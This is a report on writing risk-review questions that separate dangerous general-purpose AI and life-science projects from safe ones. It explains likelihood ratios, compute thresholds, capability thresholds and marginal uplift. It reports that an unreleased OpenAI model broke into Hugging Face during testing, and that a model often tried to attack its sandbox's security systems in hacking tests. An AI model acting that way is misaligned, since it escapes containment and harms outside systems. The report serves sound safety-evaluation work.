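# Writing risk review questions that separate dangerous general-purpose AI projects from safe ones

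## What a review question does and how to measure whether it works

Risk review means examining a project before it starts, or before its results or products reach other people, to find out whether it could cause serious harm. Universities and research funders review experiments, export-control offices review goods and software that cross borders, and AI developers review new models before release. None of them can study every project closely, so they begin with a form. Each item on the form is a review question, whose answer helps reviewers decide whether to approve the project, change it, examine it further or stop it. A screen is a set of review questions with a rule for which answers trigger closer review. It is meant to separate dangerous projects from safe ones by drawing different answers from them.

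Many review questions date from work on narrow technologies, where the answer to "Could this be misused?" was usually no. For a general-purpose AI system, one built for no single task and adaptable to many, such as a large language model, the answer is nearly always yes. Such questions are therefore bad at separating dangerous general-purpose projects from safe ones, and reviewers need different questions.

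### Who asks, who answers and what follows

In institutional research review, the funder sets the questions and the scientist answers first. Under the policy on high-risk life-science research that the United States Government (2026) issued on July 20, the lead scientist must decide before applying for federal money whether the work would bring about any of seven outcomes, such as a pathogen that spreads more easily or resists treatment, and could do society significant harm. The scientist then signs an attestation that the answer is true, and an officer of the institution certifies the application under penalty of law. If the answer is yes, the work cannot receive federal funding. If it is "potentially", a committee of at least five people at the institution carries out a risk-benefit analysis. If the funder is still considering the proposal after that, it goes to a single national review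 body, which should give its recommendation within 90 days. If the answer is no, the proposal continues, subject to the funding agency's own check. Purely computational research, including building models and software, falls outside the prohibition unless an "entity of concern", such as a listed foreign institution, takes part. According to ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a summary from the federal health-preparedness office, the policy replaced 2024 rules on dual use research of concern (DURC), the former category for life-science work that someone could readily misapply to cause serious harm. Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice to grant holders, projects already flagged stay paused until the agency has settled its own requirements.

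In export-control screening, an exporter checks an item against a control list and, where the rules require a licence, tells a government licensing office what the item is for (its end use) and who will receive it (its end user). The office can then grant the licence, attach conditions or refuse. The best-known list belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement on sensitive goods that 42 countries recognise, according to the Centre for Future Generations' policy brief *Double-edged tech*. Control lists originally focused on physical goods. Wassenaar and the matching EU regulation also cover software made for weapons development, but they exclude software that is generally available to the public, and it is unclear whether they cover general-purpose models.

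An AI developer both asks and answers its own review questions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger stricter safeguards once a model reaches them. A model that reaches High needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development as well. As OpenAI described the process in 2025, an internal group of safety leaders reviews the safeguards and can recommend approval, more testing or stronger protection, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded from its tests and from expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a new model, GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on September 3, the model can, given suitable tools and access, discover unknown flaws in a range of well-defended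 systems and work out how to attack them, without a human directing it at every stage. This conclusion did not stop the release, but it led to stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model, monitoring of everything the model did inside the company and an alignment evaluation that the model had to pass before internal use. OpenAI also planned to open the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a group of testers first.

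The three procedures differ in almost every way, but in each one the first answer comes from a party that wants the project to go ahead.

### Why a yes stopped carrying information

Export-control law takes "dual-use" to mean fit for both civilian and military purposes. Life-science policy uses the term more widely, for anything usable for both beneficial and harmful ends, and this wider sense matters for AI review. It has never excluded much in the life sciences. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* (Rappert, 2014) reports wide agreement that almost any knowledge or technique in the field could serve destructive ends. Asking whether someone might misuse a project works better when the projects are narrow and unlike one another. An office would get different answers for a road-salt study, a new milling machine and a pesticide closely related to a nerve agent.

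The question "Could this be misused?" doesn't separate dangerous general-purpose AI projects from safe ones, because the truthful answer is yes for both a spelling tutor and an autonomous hacking agent. A model that can explain chemistry to a student can also explain some of it to a poisoner. The EU AI Act defines a general-purpose model partly by its ability to competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", regardless of how it is placed on the market. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) describes how this range affects oversight. A system built to score tenants has one job, so an evaluator knows what to test and which harms to look for. A single language model can write children's stories, draft legal documents, produce computer code or rank job applicants, and each use has its own risks. These uses share only a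 few technical properties, such as model size and the amount of computing used in training, which are easy to measure but are poor proxies for harm. Rules based on those properties end up "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". The paper is about regulation, but review questions have the same problem.

A question can also become less able to separate dangerous projects from safe ones over time, even if its wording stays the same. OpenAI's framework originally had four levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical. The essay *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* concedes that one could call the lower two non-functional, since every model the company would build is at least Low everywhere and any decent model is by now at least Medium. The essay still regrets their removal, because they gave people a scale for comparing models. A level that every model reaches may help describe a model, but it cannot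 help anyone decide whether to release it. The upper levels may also be losing their use in that decision. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds.

### Screens that always fire and screens that never fire

A screen that flags every project catches all the dangerous ones but doesn't separate them from the safe ones. A screen that flags nothing also fails, and the life sciences have come close to this. Because nearly all life science could in principle be misused, the US advisory board on biosecurity defined a narrower category "of concern" in 2007. Rappert collected results from such narrower screens. The American Society for Microbiology's journals sent 3 of a sample of 16,000 manuscripts to extra biosecurity review. Nature Publishing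 Group identified dual-use potential in 28 of 74,000 biological submissions between 2005 and 2008 and rejected none of them for that reason. The Wellcome Trust, a large British research funder, flagged two applications between 2009 and early 2014 and rejected both on scientific merit.

These rates are low, roughly one in 5,300 and one in 2,600 for the two publishers, either because dangerous manuscripts are that rare or because reviewers missed some. Rappert gives two reasons to suspect that reviewers missed some. Few practising scientists knew much about how others might misuse their work, and reviewers looked at single papers, whose contribution is hard to separate from everything already published. In a 2007 survey of American scientists, nearly one in six respondents said they had changed their own research because of worries about bioterrorism, which suggests that scientists were more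 concerned than the few flags in formal review would indicate. However, only 16% of those approached completed the survey, and people who already worried about the subject were probably more likely to answer. To judge whether a review works, one needs to know not only how many projects were flagged, but also how many dangerous ones were missed and how many safe ones were flagged.

### The measures

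Doctors have long had the arithmetic for measuring how well a test works, and it also applies to review questions, because a reviewer asking a question is in much the same position as a doctor ordering a test. The arithmetic starts with four quantities.

- The base rate is the share of all reviewed projects that are in fact dangerous. Doctors call it prevalence.
- Sensitivity is the share of dangerous projects that the screen flags: flagged dangerous projects ÷ all dangerous projects.
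- Specificity is the share of safe projects that the screen lets through: unflagged safe projects ÷ all safe projects.
- The likelihood ratio is how many times likelier an answer is from a dangerous project than from a safe one. For a yes it equals sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity), and for a no it equals (1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity.

An answer with a likelihood ratio of 1 is worthless. Deeks and Altman (2004), in *Diagnostic tests 4*, report that 28.4% of patients with obstructive airway disease had smoked the equivalent of a pack a day for 40 years or more, compared with 1.4% of patients without the disease, a ratio of about 20. Among patients with the disease, 16.9% had smoked 20 to 40 such "pack years", compared with 16.7% of those without it. That ratio is 1.01, so a doctor learns almost nothing from the answer. As a rule of thumb, ratios above 10 or below 0.1 count as strong evidence.

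A high ratio does not mean that a flagged project is probably dangerous. That depends on the base rate too, and Altman and Bland (1994), in *Diagnostic tests 2*, give the formula:

chance of danger after a yes = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

In their example, 75% of patients given a liver scan had diseased livers, and an abnormal scan was right 88% of the time. In a clinic where 25% had the disease, an abnormal scan would be right 45% of the time. When a condition is very rare, most positive results are false even if the test is good. The calculation is shorter with odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false: odds after the answer = odds before × likelihood ratio.

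The last measure puts the yes and the no together in a single number. Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about the toss of a fair coin. Benish (2020), in *A Review of the Application of Information Theory to Clinical Diagnostic Testing*, applies it to medical tests. If D is the true state of the project (dangerous or safe) and each state has probability p, the uncertainty before the question is the entropy

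H(D) = −Σ p × log₂ p

and the mutual information between the state D and the answer R is

I(D;R) = H(D) − H(D|R)

where H(D|R) is the uncertainty that remains after the answer, averaged over all possible answers. Mutual information is thus the average reduction in uncertainty that an answer brings. It is zero for a screen that always fires and zero for one that never does. It also depends on the base rate, so a figure from one office does not transfer to another with a different mix of projects.

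### One thousand projects

Suppose an office receives 1,000 projects, 10 of them dangerous. The answer to "Could this be misused?" is yes for all 10, but also for 970 of the 990 safe ones. The answer to a narrower question, such as "Will the system act against live computer networks without a person approving each step?", is yes for 9 of the 10 dangerous projects and 20 of the 990 safe ones. These invented figures show how much two reasonable-sounding questions can differ in how well they separate dangerous projects from safe ones.

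| | "Could this be misused?" | Narrower question |
|---|---|---|
| Yes from dangerous projects | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Yes from safe projects | 970 of 990 | 20 of 990 |
| Sensitivity | 100% | 90% |
| Specificity | 2.0% | 98.0% |
| Likelihood ratio of a yes | 1.02 | 44.6 |
| Chance of danger after a yes | 1.02% | 31% |
| Chance of danger after a no | 0% | 0.1% |
| Mutual information | 0.0003 bits | 0.044 bits |

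For the broad question, the likelihood ratio of a yes is (10/10) ÷ (970/990) = 1 ÷ 0.980 = 1.02. Of the 980 projects marked yes, 10 are dangerous, so a yes raises the chance that a project is dangerous only from 1% to 1.02%. For the narrower question, the ratio is (9/10) ÷ (20/990) = 0.9 ÷ 0.0202 = 44.6. Of the 29 projects marked yes, 9 are dangerous, so a yes raises the chance to 31%. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the same result, since 10/990 × 44.6 = 0.45 and 0.45 ÷ 1.45 = 31%.

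The information takes one more step. Before any question, the uncertainty about a project drawn at random is

H(D) = −0.01 × log₂ 0.01 − 0.99 × log₂ 0.99 = 0.06644 + 0.01435 = 0.08079 bits

The uncertainty before any question is only 0.08079 bits, because a guess of "safe" would be right 99 times in 100. After the broad question, 98% of projects are in the yes group, where the chance of danger is 10/980 and the uncertainty is 0.08214 bits. The other 2% are certainly safe. The average uncertainty is 0.98 × 0.08214 + 0.02 × 0 = 0.08050 bits, so the question removes 0.08079 − 0.08050 = 0.00029 bits. After the narrower question, 2.9% of projects are in a yes group with an uncertainty of 0.8936 bits, and 97.1% are in a no group with 0.0117 bits. The average is 0.029 × 0.8936 + 0.971 × 0.0117 = 0.0373 bits, so this question removes 0.0808 − 0.0373 = 0.0435 bits. A perfect question would remove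 all 0.0808 bits. The narrower question removes more than half of that, and the broad one about 0.4%.

A no to the broad question clears a project for certain, but only 20 projects in 1,000 get a no. The narrower question is good, but 20 of its 29 flags are still false. With the same likelihood ratio, a yes would mean a 4% chance of danger if only one project in 1,000 were dangerous, and an 83% chance if one in 10 were. A flag from this kind of screen is therefore a reason to look more closely and seldom a reason to refuse a project, although several answers together can provide stronger evidence than one.

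The narrower question also missed one of the ten dangerous projects, and a score in bits doesn't reflect how much harm that project could do. Benish points out that the measure takes no account of the meaning or value of the states. Whether one miss in ten is tolerable depends on the possible harm, and an office that fears a catastrophe may accept hundreds of false alarms to avoid it. Plain accuracy is an even worse guide. A screen that never flagged a project would be right about 990 of the 1,000 projects, a score of 99%, and would find none of the ten dangerous ones.

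### Reliability and validity

The example assumed that each project has one answer. In practice a person gives it, and another person may give a different one. Reliability is the degree to which different reviewers, or the same reviewer twice, give the same answer about the same project. The simplest measure is the share of projects on which two reviewers agree, but some agreement comes about by luck. The kappa coefficient, set out in the guide *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, corrects for this:

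κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The correction for chance matters most for questions that nearly always get the same answer. Suppose two reviewers each say yes to 98% of projects and pick the exceptions at random. They will agree on 0.98 × 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.02, or about 96%, of projects. Reporting that figure alone would make the review look reliable, but kappa would be zero because chance accounts for all of the agreement.

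Validity is the degree to which the answers track real danger. *SPHERE* (2025), a guide to evaluating AI systems, notes that a measure can be reliable without being valid. The broad question is an example, because two careful reviewers might agree on all 1,000 projects, with a kappa of 1, and the likelihood ratio would still be 1.02. Reliability also matters, because if the answer depends on which reviewer reads the file, even a question about the right thing loses much of its power to separate dangerous projects from safe ones.

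*Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents, divides evidence for validity into types that also apply to review forms. Content validity is whether the questions cover the relevant risks, so a form that covers only biology falls short because it omits cyberattacks. Convergent evidence is about whether answers correlate with related measures, and discriminant evidence is about whether they are independent of unrelated ones, such as the length of the application. Criterion validity is agreement with an outside standard of truth, which sensitivity, specificity and the likelihood ratio already measure for yes-or-no answers.

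In risk review, the standard is hard to find. Altman and Bland could compare each liver scan with the pathology, but a reviewer who stops a project will usually never learn whether it would have done harm, and a project that goes ahead may take years to do any. Estimates of validity therefore rely on substitutes, such as expert verdicts or test cases with a known answer, and errors in the substitutes carry over into the estimates.

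### Five views and the facts that divide them

There are five main views on what to ask in place of "Could this be misused?" The first is that reviewers should ask what the project can do and check the answer against a list of dangerous outcomes or a capability threshold. The second is that abilities matter only by comparison, so reviewers should ask about marginal uplift, the extra ability to cause harm that a project gives a particular actor over a stated baseline, such as a world without AI or one with the models already public. The third, which has roots in export control, is that reviewers should focus on who will use the technology and for what. The fourth is that most of the form should be replaced with a written case in which the developer argues that this system, in this setting and with these safeguards, is safe enough. The fifth and most sceptical view is that questions about single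 projects cannot work, because the danger arises in whole lines of research or in the chain of companies and users beyond the reviewer's reach.

Much of the disagreement depends on three factual questions. The first is whether reviewers agree when they answer the same question about the same project. A list of dangerous abilities is of little use if reviewers interpret it differently, and a written case leaves them even more to judge. The second is whether anyone can measure added risk before the decision is due, which the argument for marginal uplift requires. The third is whether the answers are true. An exporter can name a false customer and a scientist can sign a mistaken attestation, so the value of asking about users and purposes depends on how often that happens and whether anyone checks.

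## Asking what a project can do

Reviewers can replace "Could this be misused?" with questions about particular dangerous results or abilities. Will this experiment make a virus spread more easily? Did training the model take more than a stated amount of computing? Can the model break into a well-defended network without human help? The answer to each of these would be no for many projects, so a yes helps reviewers identify the projects that may be dangerous.

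Questions about what a project can do are useful because a reviewer can often check the answers without trusting the applicant. For example, the reviewer can look up a pathogen on a list or count the operations in a training run. The answers don't depend on whether the applicant has good lawyers or describes the project's benefits persuasively. Some are also available before there is a model to test, because AI developers set a budget of operations before training.

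A model's abilities also outlast its developer's promises about how it will be used. A developer may intend to sell only to hospitals, but a stolen copy of its model can do whatever the original could. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), an American export rule, used this argument to justify strict control of model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone can copy weights with ordinary computers, and further copies are hard to stop after a single leak.

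An AI project can cause harm without a malicious user. During testing in 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). A form that asked only about the end user and the end use would have recorded a safety-conscious company running a test, but a question about what the model could do might have alerted reviewers to the danger.

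Choosing what to check is difficult because the things that are easiest to verify tend to be poor indicators of danger, while questions that address the danger more directly take more judgement to answer. Life-science funders, export-control officials and AI developers have each chosen a different compromise.

### From seven experiments to seven outcomes

In 2001 Australian scientists trying to develop a contraceptive for rodents reported inserting a gene into the mousepox virus. The altered virus killed many mice, including immunised and genetically resistant ones, and security specialists worried that the same technique could make smallpox deadlier. The case helped start a debate about dangerous findings. Rappert recounts that a US National Academies report, released in late 2003 and usually dated 2004, proposed that existing biosafety committees review seven kinds of "experiments of concern"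 before they begin. The policy the US government issued in July 2026 also has seven items, most of them the same.

| Experiments of concern, 2003 | Outcomes in the 2026 policy |
|---|---|
| Showing how to make a vaccine ineffective | Disrupting immunity or the effect of an immunisation |
| Conferring resistance to useful antibiotics or antivirals | Conferring resistance to useful prevention or treatment, or helping the agent evade detection |
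| Helping an agent evade diagnosis or detection | (part of the item above) |
| Making a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe virulent | Enhancing the agent's harmful consequences |
| Making a pathogen more transmissible | Increasing stability, transmissibility or ability to disseminate |
| Altering a pathogen's host range | Altering host range or the tissues the agent infects |
| Turning an agent or toxin into a weapon | (no separate item) |
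| (no item) | Making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible |
| (no item) | Creating or reconstructing an eradicated or extinct agent |

The larger change is outside the seven items. The 2026 policy describes itself as a move from a list-based to a risk-based approach. Earlier American rules also relied on lists of named pathogens and toxins. A list is quick to use, and reviewers will seldom disagree about whether anthrax is on it, but it cannot include an organism nobody has made yet. The 2026 policy covers, for example, creating "mirror organisms", hypothetical life forms built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules.

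Without a list of agents, the seven outcomes cover a great deal of harmless work. The policy defines a biological agent as almost any microbe, or component of one, that can harm a living organism. A student who alters which soil bacteria a virus can infect has therefore changed the host range of a biological agent. The student's project falls outside the policy because the policy covers only work that also "could result in significant negative societal consequences". It defines these as substantially negative effects on at least one critical system, such as public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. Its examples include a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system and trade losses in an important farm commodity. These examples are more helpful than the definition, which explains "significant" by "substantially" and so leaves the reviewer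 to decide how severe the effects must be. Much of the screening once done with the list of agents now depends on that judgement.

### How likely is likely enough?

An outcome question also has to state how probable the outcome must be. Since 2007, official American definitions have used at least three wordings.

The US advisory board on biosecurity defined dual use research of concern (DURC) in 2007 as research that, on current understanding, "can be reasonably anticipated" to yield something that others could directly misapply to threaten public health, crops, animals or the environment. Under this wording, research does not count as DURC if competent scientists would not expect the harmful result, even if that result would be terrible.

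The 2026 policy prohibits federal funding for research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of the seven outcomes and that could have the societal consequences. "Seeks" refers to the aim of the work and "achieves" to its result, so reviewers can check both against documents. "Substantial risk" is harder to check because the policy gives no number, and a reader may take it to mean either a high probability or a modest probability of something very bad.

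A wider category, which needs national review before funding, covers research that "could potentially result in" one of the outcomes. The policy doesn't define this phrase, which, read literally, includes anything that is not impossible. It does define a similar phrase, "has the potential", to mean that relevant experts would expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely.

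The same experiment can get different answers depending on how a review question is worded. Suppose a virologist thinks an experiment has a 5% chance of making a virus spread more easily. Most people wouldn't say they "reasonably anticipate" something that unlikely. Whether 5% is a "substantial risk" probably depends on the virus, since a reviewer might accept it for a mild mouse infection but not for bird flu. If the question asks whether the experiment "could potentially result in" easier spread, the answer is yes.

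Wider wording catches more dangerous projects but also flags more safe ones. The 2026 policy uses the narrower phrase for a ban and the wider one for further review, which makes sense because a mistaken flag does less harm when it leads only to a closer look. The weak point is the border between the two categories, because a scientist's decision about whether a risk is "substantial" or merely "potential" determines whether the project can receive federal money.

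No wording can catch a result that nobody foresees. The mousepox team was looking for a contraceptive, so "seeks" would not have applied, and whether the other phrases applied would have depended on what experts expected at the time. To deal with surprises, the 2026 policy requires scientists to keep evaluating funded work against the definitions. If the work may have met the definition of prohibited research, they must stop immediately and notify the funder within 24 hours.

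The exemption for computational work matters more for AI than any of these phrases. It covers even designing a new pathogen on a computer, although the policy applies once a proposal includes plans to create or modify the agent in a laboratory. Drawing the line there is defensible, because a design can't infect anyone until someone builds it, and laboratories are easier to inspect than computers. However, the person who builds it may have no federal grant and no connection with the designer. Asking "Is this purely computational?" doesn't separate a harmless protein-modelling project from a project to design pathogens, because the answer is yes for both. The White House science office is to convene a group to monitor the overlap between biology and AI.

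### What a low number of flags can show

The early life-science screens rarely flagged anything, and the few flags at the microbiology journals and Nature's publisher were typical. Rappert reports that by the end of 2006 the Wellcome Trust had picked out three proposals for extra security scrutiny and judged none of them to be a concern on balance, and that as of 2014 the Danish biosecurity centre had not identified a single publication as dual-use research of concern. Over the same period, the United States spent billions of dollars more on biodefence research, the kind of work most likely to raise concern.

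The counts alone cannot show whether dangerous research was rare or reviewers missed it, because the number of flags depends on three unknowns:

flags = (sensitivity × dangerous projects) + (1 − specificity) × safe projects

Two invented situations show how differently a screen could perform and still produce the 28 flags that Nature's publisher raised among 74,000 submissions.

| | Few dangerous papers | Many dangerous papers |
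|---|---|---|
| Dangerous papers among 74,000 | 25 | 1,000 |
| Dangerous papers flagged | 20 | 20 |
| Safe papers flagged | 8 | 8 |
| Total flags | 28 | 28 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 2% |
| Specificity | 99.99% | 99.99% |

The count shows that false alarms were rare. At most 28 safe papers were flagged, so specificity was at least 99.96% unless a large share of all submissions was dangerous. But the count reveals almost nothing about sensitivity. In the right-hand column, a flag would still be strong evidence that a paper was dangerous, with a likelihood ratio of about 180, but the absence of a flag would be almost no evidence that it was safe, with a ratio of 0.98.

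Estimating sensitivity requires experts to examine a large sample of the projects that the screen let through. If they read 1,000 unflagged papers and found none dangerous, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, by the usual statistical rule of thumb. Among roughly 74,000 papers, the screen could then have missed up to about 220 dangerous ones. The 2026 policy permits random audits of up to a quarter of all "no" attestations each year, which could supply such a sample.

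Officials treated the low counts as reassurance. According to Rappert, experience up to 2007 led the American advisory board to expect that few projects would qualify as DURC, so scientists' initial assessments need not take long. That reasoning can reinforce itself, because scientists who hurry an assessment find less, and the low count is then used to justify hurrying the next one.

The best-known alarm came in 2011, when two teams submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature* on changes that could let H5N1 bird flu pass through the air between ferrets. The experiments were already finished, and the government had not yet officially responded to the board's 2007 proposal for reviewing research.

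### A number instead of a judgement

The export rule of January 2025 used a number instead of a word such as "substantial". It required a licence to export the weights of a closed-weight model (one whose developer does not publish the weights) if training had taken more than 10²⁶ computational operations. The total included later fine-tuning but not the collection of training data. The Bureau of Industry and Security called computing a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance, because models of a given design generally improve as developers use more computing. It said that it would consider better measures as they became available.

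The Bureau set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations because a control might still have some effect there, not because danger begins there. It acknowledged that smaller models had already shown worrying abilities, but controlling them would not have worked because their weights were stored all over the world and foreign suppliers offered similar models. It expected the next generation, at 10²⁶ operations, to make threatening activities significantly easier. The rule also exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight model, since an adversary could download the stronger one. The government rescinded the rule in May 2025, the month exporters were due to begin complying.

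The proxy has since become weaker. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published data on how the company trains its models. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms. However, a commenter on the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may still have used more. The 10²⁶ threshold might therefore catch the top few models and miss very capable ones just behind them.

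Other measures of training have a similar weakness. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities, Radar Digital reports. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than its o3 model but scored 137, against 149 for o3. These comparisons are rough because the companies use different text and the tests had different settings, but they show that reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model learns from rewards, can add a lot of ability that pretraining loss doesn't measure. Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining alone might encourage developers to do more reinforcement learning, with safety risks of its own.

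A regulator could respond by lowering the threshold. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the company has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ operations since June 2026, and that a threshold of 10²⁶ alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. The EU AI Act already uses 10²⁵ to identify general-purpose models with systemic risk. But a lower threshold also covers more models that pose little danger. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ by the end of 2028. The research group Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to either cope with large numbers of models or raise their thresholds over time.

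Regulators need to raise the compute threshold as computing gets cheaper, to keep the number of flagged models manageable, but they also need to lower it as algorithms improve, to keep flagging models with the same abilities. No fixed threshold can do both, and regulators who adjust it over time have to account for both trends.

A computing threshold can play a more modest role as a first filter. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that such thresholds should only identify models that may be risky, which developers would then report to regulators and test. The test results, rather than the number of operations, would inform the choice of safeguards. A false alarm would lead only to a notification and some testing, but a risky model below the threshold may never be tested, so the threshold should be low and regulators should revise it often.

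### Testing for the ability itself

AI developers' own frameworks address the danger more directly, because they set thresholds for what a model can do. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important real-world systems without human help. The second is to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

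OpenAI has described how it decided that GPT-6 Astra had reached this level. The model first scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that some of the test material had been in the model's training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws during the test. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It chained flaws together in the browser to let a web page run commands on the host computer, and it went from an ordinary account to full control of the operating system.

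This is much better evidence of danger than a count of operations, but it takes more interpretation than checking whether a count exceeds 10²⁶. The capability threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, and the published examples concern a browser, its V8 component and an operating system. OpenAI judged that this was enough, which seems reasonable, but another company could ask for more after seeing the same results.

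Developers often settle such doubts by reversing the burden of proof. Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes how the company acted on the same basis on August 7, 2026, three and a half weeks before it concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. Google DeepMind's framework leaves a margin by setting alert thresholds below its critical levels. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro reached its alert threshold for cyberattacks, although Google judged that the model had not reached the critical level. Asking "Can you rule out that the model can do this?" will catch more dangerous models than asking "Can the model do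 this?", but it will also raise more false alarms.

Reviewers can also rate a project's capabilities too low. Constantin reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do. When safeguards depend on a capability rating, a project rated too low won't get the safeguards it needs.

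A capability threshold also doesn't measure what a model tends to do, so a reviewer who sees only capability ratings can miss differences in behaviour. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks in a simulated environment where they could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, rated High, tried to do so in 56% of tests. Astra, which has the higher rating of Critical, never did. That doesn't make Astra safer overall, because a malicious user could do more with it, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

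### When every leading model is over the line

OpenAI's models were approaching its High threshold for biology in June 2025. The company released its first model treated as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, and by September it had released one it rated Critical. If every leading model passes a threshold, a yes to "Is this model past the threshold?" will have a likelihood ratio of 1 among those models, just as a yes to "Could this be misused?" does.

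The threshold can still separate leading models from smaller and older ones, which matters to a regulator who sees the whole market, and it can still determine which safeguards a developer must have. But it no longer helps anyone choose between two leading models.

One remedy is to replace questions once every model passes them, as test designers already do. OpenAI has dropped some of its tests of resistance to malicious instructions hidden in documents and web pages because recent models had nearly perfect scores. It has also introduced harder safety tests built from conversations that earlier models handled badly. Capability thresholds could similarly gain further levels. They could also use quantities instead of a yes or no, such as how many hardened systems a model broke into, how long it took and how much human help it needed. Those figures would still differ between two models that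 both count as Critical.

More levels would help a university ethics board or a company's product reviewers very little. Most of the projects they see use the same few models, so a question about the model gets the same answer for a spelling tutor as for a hacking agent. The projects differ in the system each one builds around the model. For instance, OpenAI's published scores for Astra on the V8 flaws come from the wider access that selected users get, not from the version ordinary customers receive.

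A project-level question should therefore cover the model together with its tools and permissions. One possible wording is: "With the tools, accounts and network access it will have in this project, can the system find and exploit a flaw in a live computer system without a person approving the step?" The answer is no for the tutor, because it has no network access, and yes for the agent. A reviewer can check part of the answer against the project's technical settings but must test the finished system for the rest, which takes longer than looking up the developer's rating of the model.

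## Asking what a project adds to existing risk

Suppose one company trains the first model that can guide a beginner through making a nerve agent. Another company later trains a model with the same ability, when anyone can already download one. The answer to "Can the model guide a beginner through making a nerve agent?" is yes for both companies. But if reviewers ask "How much easier does this model make it?", the answer is much easier for the first company's model and perhaps only slightly easier for the second's.

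That extra ability is marginal uplift. For a particular attacker and a particular attack, it is a subtraction:

marginal uplift = chance of success with the project − chance of success under the baseline

The question has to specify the kind of attacker, because a model that explains standard laboratory methods may help a beginner a lot but not help an experienced chemist at all. It also has to specify the baseline, and most disagreement about marginal uplift is about which baseline to use.

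### The case for comparing

Nearly every general-purpose system has some harmful use, so reviewers can tell dangerous projects from safe ones only by asking how much each adds to existing risk. A spelling tutor that runs on a public language model gives a poisoner nothing that the public model didn't already offer, so its uplift is about zero. A project that retrains the same model on unpublished toxicology data might have a large uplift.

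*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) brought this reasoning into the debate about open models, whose weights anyone can download. It proposed a framework for judging these models by what they add to existing technology. The American export rule of 2025 used a similar comparison to exempt closed models weaker than the best open one.

Reviewers can often compare two risks when they can't estimate either one. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) point out that catastrophes are rare, depend on context and leave little data, which makes the total risk from a model hard to quantify. In *MARIA*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) describe a similar problem for organisations that want to replace an existing process with an AI system.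 Often nobody knows how well the old process worked, because the outcomes arrive late or never become known, but the organisation can still compare it with the AI system. Comparison also cancels some errors, since a reviewer who overestimates an attacker's chance of success by the same amount in both estimates still gets the right difference.

Other fields already make such comparisons. The GAMAB principle in European transport regulation (named for its French initials) requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Williams and colleagues note that biosecurity reviewers sometimes reason that one more laboratory studying a virus adds little risk if several already study it, while work on a new pathogen adds more. But those laboratories are strictly regulated, while frontier AI developers mostly are not.

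### Four baselines

The oldest baseline is a world without AI, in which an attacker has books, colleagues and a search engine. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that studies of uplift in weapons and cyberattacks typically compare a model with what people can find on the internet. This baseline counts everything that AI has added, including what other projects added.

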